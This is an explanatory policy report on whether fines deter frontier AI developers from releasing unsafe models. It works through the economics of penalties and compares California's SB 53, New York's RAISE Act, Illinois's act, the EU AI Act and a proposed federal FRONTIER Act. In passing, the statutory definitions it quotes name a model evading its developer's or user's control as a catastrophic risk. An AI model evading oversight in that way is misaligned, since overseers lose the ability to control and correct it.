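# Can fines deter frontier AI developers from deploying inadequately safe systems?

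## How a fine is meant to change a company's decision

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed legal safety duties on them, and rely largely on fines to enforce those duties. A fine is meant to influence what a company does with a finished model. Suppose a developer has a model ready in March, but the safety work that the law requires will take until June. The company can break the law by releasing in March, or comply by waiting until June. It has to weigh the customers and investment that a three-month head start might win, which would otherwise go to a rival, against the chance that a regulator finds out and fines it.

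### The break-even fine

The standard analysis of such a choice comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offending as a decision like any other. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources for something else. Becker assumed only that offenders respond to benefits and costs, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly.

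Let g be the gain from violation: whatever the company earns or saves by breaking the rule, including the value of releasing earlier. Let F be the fine and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. With probability p the company is left with g − F, and otherwise it keeps the whole of g. On average it gets

p(g − F) + (1 − p)g = g − pF.

A company that cares only about its average return does better by breaking the rule when its gain from the violation, g, exceeds the expected penalty, pF, where p is the probability of being fined and F is the size of the fine. To deter such a company, the fine must therefore exceed the break-even level, g/p.

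As a hypothetical example, if the head start is worth $200 million and the company has a one-in-five chance of being fined, the break-even fine is $200 million divided by 0.2, or $1 billion. The fine has to be five times the gain because the company pays nothing for four violations in five. A fine of $500 million, two and a half times the gain, would still leave the company $100 million ahead on average.

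g is the difference between two courses of action, not the model's total revenue. A model might earn $5 billion over its life while the gain from violation is only $200 million, because a June release would have earned most of the money anyway. But if being first decides who keeps the market, g could be close to the full $5 billion.

If p, the chance that the company pays the fine, is halved to one in ten, the break-even fine doubles to $2 billion. If the fine stays at $1 billion, the expected penalty drops to $100 million and violation becomes profitable again. For a company indifferent to risk, halving the probability weakens deterrence exactly as much as halving the fine. Becker showed that an offender who dislikes risk responds more to the size of the punishment, while one who enjoys risk responds more to its likelihood. The estimates available to Becker, for seven felonies including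 robbery and burglary, mostly showed that likelihood had the larger effect. But they concern individual criminals, so they are weak evidence about how a board of directors would respond.

Late payment also weakens a fine, because the company can use the money in the meantime. If it earns a yearly return r on its capital and pays after t years, the fine costs it only F/(1 + r)^t in today's money, and the break-even fine rises to g(1 + r)^t/p. At a return of 10 percent, $1 billion due in five years is worth about $620 million now, and the break-even fine in the example rises from $1 billion to about $1.6 billion. At 30 percent it would be about $3.7 billion, so delay helps fast-growing companies most.

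Penalties are sometimes delayed for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, opened a case against the investment adviser George Jarkesy and his firm in 2013 and eventually ordered a civil penalty of $300,000. An appeals court threw out the order because the defendants had a right to a jury, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy et al* (2024), leaving no penalty in place eleven years after the case began. The courts' decisions rested on a constitutional question that most enforcement actions do not raise, so the case is not a good guide to the usual delay.

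Regulators and courts also make mistakes, which weaken deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement. Clearing a guilty company lowers the expected penalty for violating, and fining an innocent one lowers the benefit of complying. Suppose a regulator investigates one developer in five regardless of conduct, wrongly clears a tenth of the violators it investigates, and wrongly fines a tenth of the compliers. Breaking the rule then raises a company's chance of a fine from 2 percent to 18 percent. Without errors, the increase would be 20 points instead of 16, so the errors raise the break-even fine from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. A vaguely worded safety duty would presumably make both errors more common.

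### Deterring a violation and pricing it

A fine deters when the company does this calculation, roughly or precisely, and decides to comply. If the calculation favours violation, the company carries on and pays the fine if it has to, which is called pricing the fine in.

Critics objected that fines let people buy offences as they buy bread. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, and that the price of stealing a car might be six months in jail. The practical issue is then how high to set the price. If deterrence were the only aim, Becker observed, a government could raise the probability of conviction close to one and make the punishment exceed the gain, much as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had recommended in the eighteenth century. Economists more often want a fine to reflect the harm done, so that an offender goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the harm.

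Whether a fine deters a developer or merely sets a price for deploying depends on how much the developer stands to gain. If the chance of paying a $1 billion fine is one in five, its expected cost is $200 million, so it deters only developers who would gain less than that. The gain can also change quickly, since a rival's announcement might double the value of a release overnight while the statutory fine stays the same.

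On one view, the size of a fine matters less than this arithmetic implies. Living Economics, drawing on a 1984 article by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, points out that a sanction makes costs jump at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct, while a price rises without a jump. It argues that most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right standard may matter more than choosing the exact penalty. That claim is about people in general, and whether it holds for a company with $200 million at stake is an empirical question.

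### Fines and other sanctions

Most of the money that regulators collect from companies without a criminal conviction comes from civil penalties. In the Jarkesy case, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished these penalties by their purpose, which is to punish or deter and not solely to restore the position before the violation. The size of an SEC penalty depends on factors such as culpability and past offences, and the agency does not have to give the money to victims.

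Compensation, by contrast, follows the victim's loss. A developer whose early release hurt nobody would owe none, however much it had gained.

Disgorgement, the surrender of profits, is based on the violator's gain. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the SEC sought more than $4.1 million from a man who had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency need not prove that investors lost money, because the remedy is meant to take away the wrongdoer's gain. Disgorgement covers only the net profits that the violation caused.

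Making a company surrender its profits removes the expected gain from a violation only if detection is certain. When F = g in the inequality, violation is profitable whenever p is less than one. In the invented example, the company would hand back $200 million one time in five and keep it the other four, for an average profit of $160 million. The parties would also dispute how much of the model's revenue was due to those three months and how much would have arrived anyway.

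A stop order is a regulator's or court's order to suspend or restrict a model's development or use. It mainly reduces the company's gain from releasing early, whereas a fine sets a cost against that gain. If the order comes before release, the company has no head start to weigh against a fine, but if it comes well after release, the company has already gained much of what it wanted.

Where conduct may be criminal, American prosecutors can also use two kinds of agreement. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them later if the company pays and meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges. The Manhattan Institute's *Justice Out of the Shadows* describes the difference as more one of form than substance. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, covered 152 of these agreements. Typical terms include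 a reformed compliance programme, restitution to victims and cooperation in investigating individuals, sometimes with an independent monitor whom the company pays. The Justice Department uses these agreements because prosecuting a company can harm bystanders. The usual example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed after its conviction for destroying records related to the energy company Enron, with the loss of thousands of jobs. The 12 judges who answered GAO's questions said they were generally not involved in the process.

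Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, which is hostile to such agreements, says that the company typically pays, promises reform and has any charges dropped after two or three years. The agreement adds the costs of reform and monitoring to F. It also adds a threat, because a company that breaks the terms can still be prosecuted for the original offence. But negotiation can also reduce F.

Recent policy has widened the discounts. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for corporate criminal cases, under which companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much less, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains. Some companies that do not qualify for full relief can still get a non-prosecution agreement, with no monitor and a cut of 50 to 75 percent from the low end of the guideline range,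 according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. With a 75 percent cut to the invented $1 billion fine, a company that confesses pays $250 million for certain, while one that stays silent, with a one-in-five chance of being caught, pays $200 million on average. Confessing would be cheaper only if the cut exceeded 80 percent. The policy covers criminal matters, so it would reach a frontier developer only where breaking a safety duty also involved a crime such as fraud.

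### What a deployment decision covers

Deploying a model, in the broad sense, means putting it to use, either by releasing it to the public or by running it inside the company that made it. Statutes can define the word more narrowly. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. It also excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

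SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. This report calls a system inadequately safe if the developer releases it or uses it internally in breach of a legal safety duty or of a framework the law requires it to follow.

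Internal use affects both the gain from deploying a model and the chance of being caught, and so whether a fine deters the developer. A model that writes code for its own developer produces a gain before any customer has seen it, and outsiders are less likely to notice that a safety step was missed.

A developer can breach its safety framework without causing an accident. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it only if the tank ruptures. A fine for using the tank can be smaller and deter just as well, because the expected harm from a bad tank is less than the harm from an actual spill. The smaller fine helps when the company could not pay for the harm from a spill. But someone has to inspect the tank. A regulator enforcing a safety framework likewise has to discover what a developer did or failed to do before release, and the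 probability of a fine, p, depends on how well it can do so.

The framework provisions of SB 53 require internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its framework, but they let the company choose whether the chief executive, the board or a safety committee makes the final decision about deployment. The simple model treats the company as one actor with one set of gains and costs. Polinsky and Shavell note that harm often comes from a principal and an agent, such as a firm and its employee, and that many of the model's conclusions still hold when the sanction falls on the firm. But the employee's interests may differ from the firm's. An executive whose bonus or reputation depends on a March release could favour it even if the expected penalty exceeds the company's gain, particularly if the fine will arrive after that executive has left.

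### Three views of fines

People disagree about fines for frontier developers largely because they make different assumptions about the company's gain (g), the probability of a fine (p) and the size of the fine (F). One view is that fines deter if legislators make them large enough and regulators make them likely enough. A second is that the fines companies actually face are smaller than the gain, so companies pay them as a cost of business. A third is that no fine could deter a company if the harm might exceed everything it owns, or if it believes that losing a race to a rival would be worse than any penalty.

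## The fines frontier developers can face

As of December 2026, two laws allow a regulator to fine a frontier developer over safety. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August. Laws in New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce daily fines and override much of the three states' laws.

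| Law | Fines possible from | Maximum fine | How violations count | Who enforces | Can releasing an unsafe model bring a fine in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million | Per violation | State Attorney General | No, only if the release breaks the developer's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | First violation, then each later one | State Attorney General | No, with the same exception |
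| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit duties from 2028) | $1 million, then $3 million | First violation, then each later one | State Attorney General | No, with the same exception from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Ceiling depends on turnover | European Commission | Yes, if the developer failed to mitigate systemic risk |
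| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Proposed in July 2026 | $1 million, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Each day is a separate violation | US Attorney General, and for most duties state ones | Only after an emergency order |

A fine can deter only the conduct that the law punishes, so the last column matters as much as the maximum.

### California

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024. It would have required developers to take safety measures before they began training a large model, including building in the means to shut it down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the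 model, rising to 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

A developer that spent $100 million on computing to train a model would have risked a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. At $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million, so it would have risen as models grew, without new legislation. But what a company spends on training a model may be far from what it gains by releasing the model three months early.

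Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The new bill was much narrower, and legislators had weakened it further before he signed it, to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

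SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish a basic report on it and report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to do so.

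The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

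The text in AGORA lists four kinds of conduct that can lead to a fine:

- failing to publish or send the state a required document, such as the safety framework or the report due when a model is deployed
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
- failing to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it
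- failing to comply with the developer's own framework.

The size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty section provides only for fines, though the act leaves remedies under other laws in place.

SB 53 does not specify how to count a continuing violation. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test before release, but the developer releases the model on 1 March and does not finish the test until 1 June. A court might treat that as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. If it instead counted each of the 92 days as a separate violation, the maximum would be $92 million.

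### New York and Illinois

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also banned the deployment of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, along with a court order against the developer.

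That version never took effect. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that is the act's final form, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original article with one that closely follows SB 53. It removes the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cuts the penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, which brings them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

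New York punishes the same conduct as California, but some of its terms are stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including ones that require more reporting or publication.

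One provision of the amended act does make deployment itself unlawful. A large developer may not build, release or run a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so a developer could file it however dangerous its model was. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the costs.

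This daily penalty may also affect how courts count the more serious violations. The act fines developers per day for a missing disclosure statement but per violation for breaching a framework. A developer's lawyers would argue that legislators could have set a daily fine for framework breaches too, had they wanted to. Illinois's law has the same two provisions.

Illinois became the third state to legislate when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, and the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The maximum fines match New York's, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows a fine for failing to have the audit done.

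The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the act's section on framework and publication duties, and must explain any material deviation. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General.

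A bad audit is not itself grounds for a fine, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its framework, which is. In the break-even calculation, the audit raises the probability of a fine, p, but does not change its size, F. Because the audit checks whether the developer did what it promised, a developer that promised very little could pass.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will therefore have no framework duty to enforce during 2027.

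Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. The fines could add up, since each state enforces its own law. From 2028, the three states could fine a developer a total of up to $3 million for breaking one commitment if it is a first violation in each state, and up to $7 million if it is a repeat violation in each.

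### The European Union

The European Union's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

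The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. SB 53 has no such condition for a developer that violates its own framework, so a developer that did so despite taking care would be liable in California but perhaps not in Europe.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four kinds of conduct that can be fined. The broadest is infringing the relevant provisions of the Act. The others are failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and failing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

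The "relevant provisions" include a safety duty in Article 55. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must assess and mitigate those risks. A developer that released such a model without adequate mitigation could therefore be fined, regardless of the commitments in its own framework. SB 53 and the amended New York and Illinois laws contain no equivalent duty.

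Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission's powers to evaluate models and restrict access took effect on the same day as the fines. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a restriction.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill dated 22 July 2026, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Jay Obernolte. Most of its duties resemble those in state laws: a published framework, an annual audit, reports on new models and reports of incidents. A developer that broke them would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The maximum penalty for the three-month breach in the California example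 would then be $92 million, with no dispute over how many violations to count. Courts could also order the developer to comply.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 about what goes into a framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements, so a developer could not choose all of its own commitments. The bill is more lenient about false statements, because it would punish only knowingly inaccurate statements in the report that accompanies a new model. SB 53 covers any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

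"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the economists' test of whether an activity's gain exceeds its harm.

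Under this duty, a developer can be fined for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, misreporting its findings, or not reporting what the developer will do about them, but not for failing the test. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could later challenge a final order in court. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

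Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $920 million over 92 days. That is close to the $1 billion break-even fine in the earlier example, which assumed a one-in-five chance of paying. The chance would probably be much higher here, since the government would already be watching a model it had ordered withdrawn. Such a fine could plausibly deter a company that stood to gain $200 million.

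Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could also face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike a fine on the company, this would put the executive who makes the decision at personal risk.

But all of these penalties apply only to conduct after the order. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model on 1 March, receives an order on 1 April and complies at once. It keeps whatever it gained from a month on the market, and it would face a fine for March only if the release also broke one of the bill's other duties, such as following the developer's own framework.

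The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the sponsors mean to displace, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce most of the federal duties instead.

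If the bill passed, state fines could stop applying to developers before the main federal fines replaced them, because the bill's framework, audit and registration duties would begin a year after enactment, while its clause on state law has no such delay.

### Safety duties and transparency duties

A safety duty requires a developer to reduce a risk to some level before releasing or using a model, or not to release it at all. A transparency duty governs the information a developer provides, for example by requiring it to publish a framework, report an incident or tell the truth about test results. A developer could meet every transparency duty and still release a dangerous model.

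Of the laws in force or due to take effect, only the EU's sets a safety duty of its own and backs it with a fine. The state laws require developers to follow their own frameworks. This can make a careless release illegal, but the developer decides how much care to promise. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but it does not have to set any particular limit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 prescribes no standards for what developers disclose.

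Suppose two developers release their models without an outside test of whether the models can help with biological weapons. The first promised in its framework to complete the test before any release, so it has broken SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million. The second wrote that it "considers relevant evidence, which may include outside tests", so it may not have broken the law, although its model is just as risky. If it hasn't, F is zero for that company, and neither a higher maximum fine nor a more vigilant regulator would change its decision.

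This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that expects to be tempted to release a model early can lower its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework beforehand. It can also change the framework later, because all three state laws let a developer make a material change and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this means a company could drop the promised test, release the model the same week and publish its justification weeks later. That might violate the ban on misleading statements if the old framework was still on the company's website, but this is unclear from the statutes.

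Other pressures discourage weak or vague frameworks. Customers, journalists and legislators can read the frameworks, and a company that weakened its own just before a release would have to justify the change publicly. New York also requires more detail, which leaves less room for vagueness. It is hard to judge from the texts of the laws how strong these pressures are.

Transparency duties can also affect safety indirectly. When a large developer deploys a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A company that did a poor assessment must either reveal this or mislead the public, and misleading the public can bring a fine. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

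Hiding a test result would often be worth a great deal to a company, which weakens the deterrent effect of the fine for misleading the public. If honestly reporting a failed test would force the company to postpone its release from March to June, a false report would preserve the whole value of its head start. In the earlier example, that value is $200 million, while the maximum fine is $1 million.

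A broad safety duty is harder to enforce than a specific promise in a developer's framework, because the regulator has to prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Experts may disagree about that, and a developer that expects a long dispute will think it less likely that it will ever have to pay. With a specific promise, the regulator can compare what the company wrote with what it did. The state fines may therefore be more certain in the cases they reach, though the EU's fines cover more of the conduct that matters.

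## The case that large and likely fines deter

Supporters of fines would say that California's low maximum is a reason to raise the fine rather than abandon fines, since a legislature can increase the amount and a regulator can hire more investigators. They assume that companies compare what a violation earns with what it is likely to cost, that a larger fine can make up for the violations nobody catches, and that a company afraid of a fine will press the managers who decide when to release a model.

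*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies that copy a rival by training on its model's outputs. It proves that some finite penalty always stops the copying completely if detection is reliable. The proof assumes that firms maximise their expected return, so it supports the logic of the view but is not evidence of how real companies behave.

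### The optimal penalty

A fine above the break-even level, g/p, stops a violation however little harm it does. Economists usually want to stop only the violations that do more harm than good. Let h be the expected harm to everyone else from an early release. Society is better off with the release if g > h, while the company goes ahead if g > pF. The company's choice matches society's interest when

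pF = h, or F = h/p.

This fine is the optimal penalty, and 1/p is the multiplier that offsets imperfect detection. If a company has a one-in-five chance of paying, it should owe five times the harm. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the formula to Bentham. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies it to the extra damages that American courts award on top of compensation, and argues that courts should ordinarily award these if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

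In the running example, the head start is worth $200 million and the chance of a fine is one in five. Suppose that skipping the last three months of safety work adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident costing $500 billion. The expected harm is then $50 million and the optimal penalty is $250 million, a quarter of the break-even fine. A company facing a $250 million fine expects to pay $50 million, so it releases in March. An economist would approve because the gain exceeds the expected harm by $150 million. A fine slightly above $1 billion would make the same company wait until June.

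If the added chance of an accident is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $500 million and the optimal penalty is $2.5 billion. A $1 billion fine is enough to make the company wait, but another developer might gain $400 million from the same head start. That developer would pay only $200 million on average under the $1 billion fine, so it would release even though the expected harm exceeds its gain. The $2.5 billion fine stops both developers, and the regulator does not need to know what either stood to gain.

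Many people would object to the case in which economists count a company's violation of a safety law as a success. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers doubt whether gains from harmful acts should count at all. Excluding those gains would favour more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. The doubt is especially strong when developers are racing each other. If $170 million of the $200 million comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, the industry's net gain is only $30 million, which is less than the $50 million of expected harm. However, users also benefit from getting a better model three months sooner, and the company's gain does not include all of that benefit. A legislature that simply wants companies to obey its safety law should set the fine no lower than g/p, and raise it whenever h/p is higher.

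### Making fines likely as well as large

A larger fine can offset a lower chance of detection, so a government could raise fines and spend less on investigators. Polinsky and Shavell show that in the basic model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is the largest possible fine with a correspondingly low chance of paying it. They think governments could readily double many corporate fines, which are often tiny relative to company assets.

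However, huge, rare fines work badly when regulators sometimes accuse the wrong company. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies how to deter people from gaming an automated classifier, finds that the best penalty can be below the maximum when false accusations do harm. In its worked case, the best response to a larger gain from cheating is to increase detection and keep the penalty the same.

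*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also emphasizes detection, using illustrative figures for a data-protection law. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of another 1 billion. It does better to comply if the chance of a breach that leads to a sanction is above 2.9 percent. Because the fine is so much larger than the saving, compliance depends on whether the regulator can find violations. California's fine, by contrast, would be too small even if detection were certain, unless reputational damage made up the difference.

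Reducing fines for violators who report themselves is an inexpensive way to find violations, and it need not weaken deterrence much. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, violators have a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected fine of $100, so charging $99 to those who report themselves is enough to make them do so. The regulator also learns of the violation sooner, which may limit the harm.

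Deterrence depends on how likely a company thinks a fine is, which may differ from the true probability. If companies take a year to notice that regulators now catch 15 percent of violators instead of 10, the extra enforcement adds little deterrence during that year. Safety fines for frontier developers date only from 2026, so developers have little experience for estimating how likely a fine is.

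### Basing the fine on harm, gain or turnover

A regulator could base a fine on the harm a violation causes or on the violator's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue for harm, because even a small underestimate of the gain can leave a violation profitable. If a violator earns $1,000 and a court takes away $950, the violator is $50 ahead however much harm it did. They calculated the effect of such errors for a million people whose gains and harms each ranged evenly from $1 to $100. When courts misjudged both by up to $1, gain-based liability cut social welfare by 32 percent from its best possible level, and harm-based liability cut it by less than 1 percent. Even when courts misjudged harm by up to $25, the loss under harm-based liability was only 4 percent.

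Estimates of the expected harm from frontier AI could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a much larger error than those in the calculation. If the true expected harm is $500 million and the regulator puts it at $50 million, the fine falls from $2.5 billion to $250 million, and the $200 million head start becomes profitable again. A company's sales figures and forecasts at least give some evidence of its gain. A regulator can also allow for error by setting the fine at twice its estimate of g/p, which would still deter if it had underestimated the gain by up to half.

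The regulator could avoid forecasting the harm by imposing penalties only after it occurs. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that liability for actual harm requires no estimate of expected harm but deters less when injurers might escape suit. It also deters less when they could not afford to pay.

Turnover is easier to measure than harm or gain, and a fine based on it grows with the company, as the EU's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover does. Bentham wanted fines to depend on "the fortune of the offender", but Becker argued that if the aim is to minimise the social loss from offences, fines should depend on the harm and not the offender's income. A company that cares only about its average return gives the same weight to an expected loss of $200 million whether its turnover is $1 billion or $100 billion.

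On that reasoning, turnover is useful only as a stand-in for gain or harm. It is plausible as one, since a company with more customers probably earns more from a head start and exposes more people to a faulty model, but it can be far off for particular companies. The European Commission could fine a young developer with a turnover of €1 billion at most €30 million, even if the developer was competing for a market worth many times that. For the same lapse, it could fine a conglomerate with a turnover of €300 billion up to €9 billion.

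### Why advocates prefer fines to bans

A regulator needs to know only the harm and the probability of a fine to set the optimal penalty, because the company already knows what a delay would cost. Banning the right releases would require the regulator to judge whether each one would do more harm than good. A company facing a fine may also find a cheaper way to reduce the risk than delaying the release, such as releasing on schedule with the riskiest capabilities switched off. Developers that obey the law can keep releasing new models.

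Fines also raise revenue. Becker preferred them to prison wherever they were feasible because a fine transfers money from the offender to the rest of society, while prison uses up guards' and prisoners' time. A ban raises no revenue and can deprive the public of a useful product.

These advantages depend on a reasonable estimate of the harm, h. Without one, a regulator would have to guess how large the fine should be, much as it would have to guess whether to impose a ban.

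### Managers and shareholders

The company pays the fine, so the loss falls on its shareholders. In principle, this gives them strong reason to have the board pay and supervise managers in ways that discourage violations. But the penalties an employer can threaten an employee with are limited. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993) gives the example of an employee who has a 4 percent chance of causing a $500,000 accident if careless and a 1 percent chance if careful. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and reduces expected harm by $15,000.

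After an accident, the company can at most withhold the employee's wage of $32,323. Carelessness raises the risk of an accident by three percentage points, so it costs the employee only about $970 in expected wages, which is less than the cost of taking care. The employee therefore stays careless, even though the company pays for every accident in full. If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, the expected cost of carelessness rises to about $4,000 and the employee takes care. The company's cost per unit of output then falls from $50,000 to $38,000, even though it must pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a personal fine.

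Suppose an executive owns 0.1 percent of a frontier developer and will get a $5 million bonus for a March release. If the fine is $2 billion, twice the break-even level, the company loses $200 million on average from the violation. The executive's share of that loss is only $200,000, so he or she still comes out $4.8 million ahead. A founder with a 10 percent stake and the same bonus would bear an average loss of $20 million, and would presumably wait.

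Supporters of fines can reply that the company should defer the bonus and cancel it if a fine arrives, even if the executive has left by then. But with a one-in-five chance of a fine, the risk of losing a $5 million bonus costs the executive only $1 million on average. To change the executive's mind, the company would have to put about $24 million of pay at risk, including the bonus.

Managers can lose more from personal fines and prison terms, like those the FRONTIER Act proposes for defying an emergency order, than from anything their employer can withhold. Corporate fines can also discourage companies from supervising their staff, because finding and reporting employees' violations can make the company liable. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on this problem.

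### When fines make companies too cautious

Craswell (1999) explains in *Deterrence and Damages* that if the law is clear and courts never make mistakes, even an infinite fine does not make companies too cautious, because companies can avoid it by complying. But if companies cannot tell exactly what the law requires, then to avoid a fine they may take more care than is worthwhile.

Craswell describes a firm with a 1 percent chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. Changing its operations would reduce the damage to $5 million, which would be worth $10,000 to society. If the firm has only a one-in-four chance of paying for a leak, the change saves it $2,500. Multiplying the damages it must pay by four raises that saving to $10,000 and restores the right incentive.

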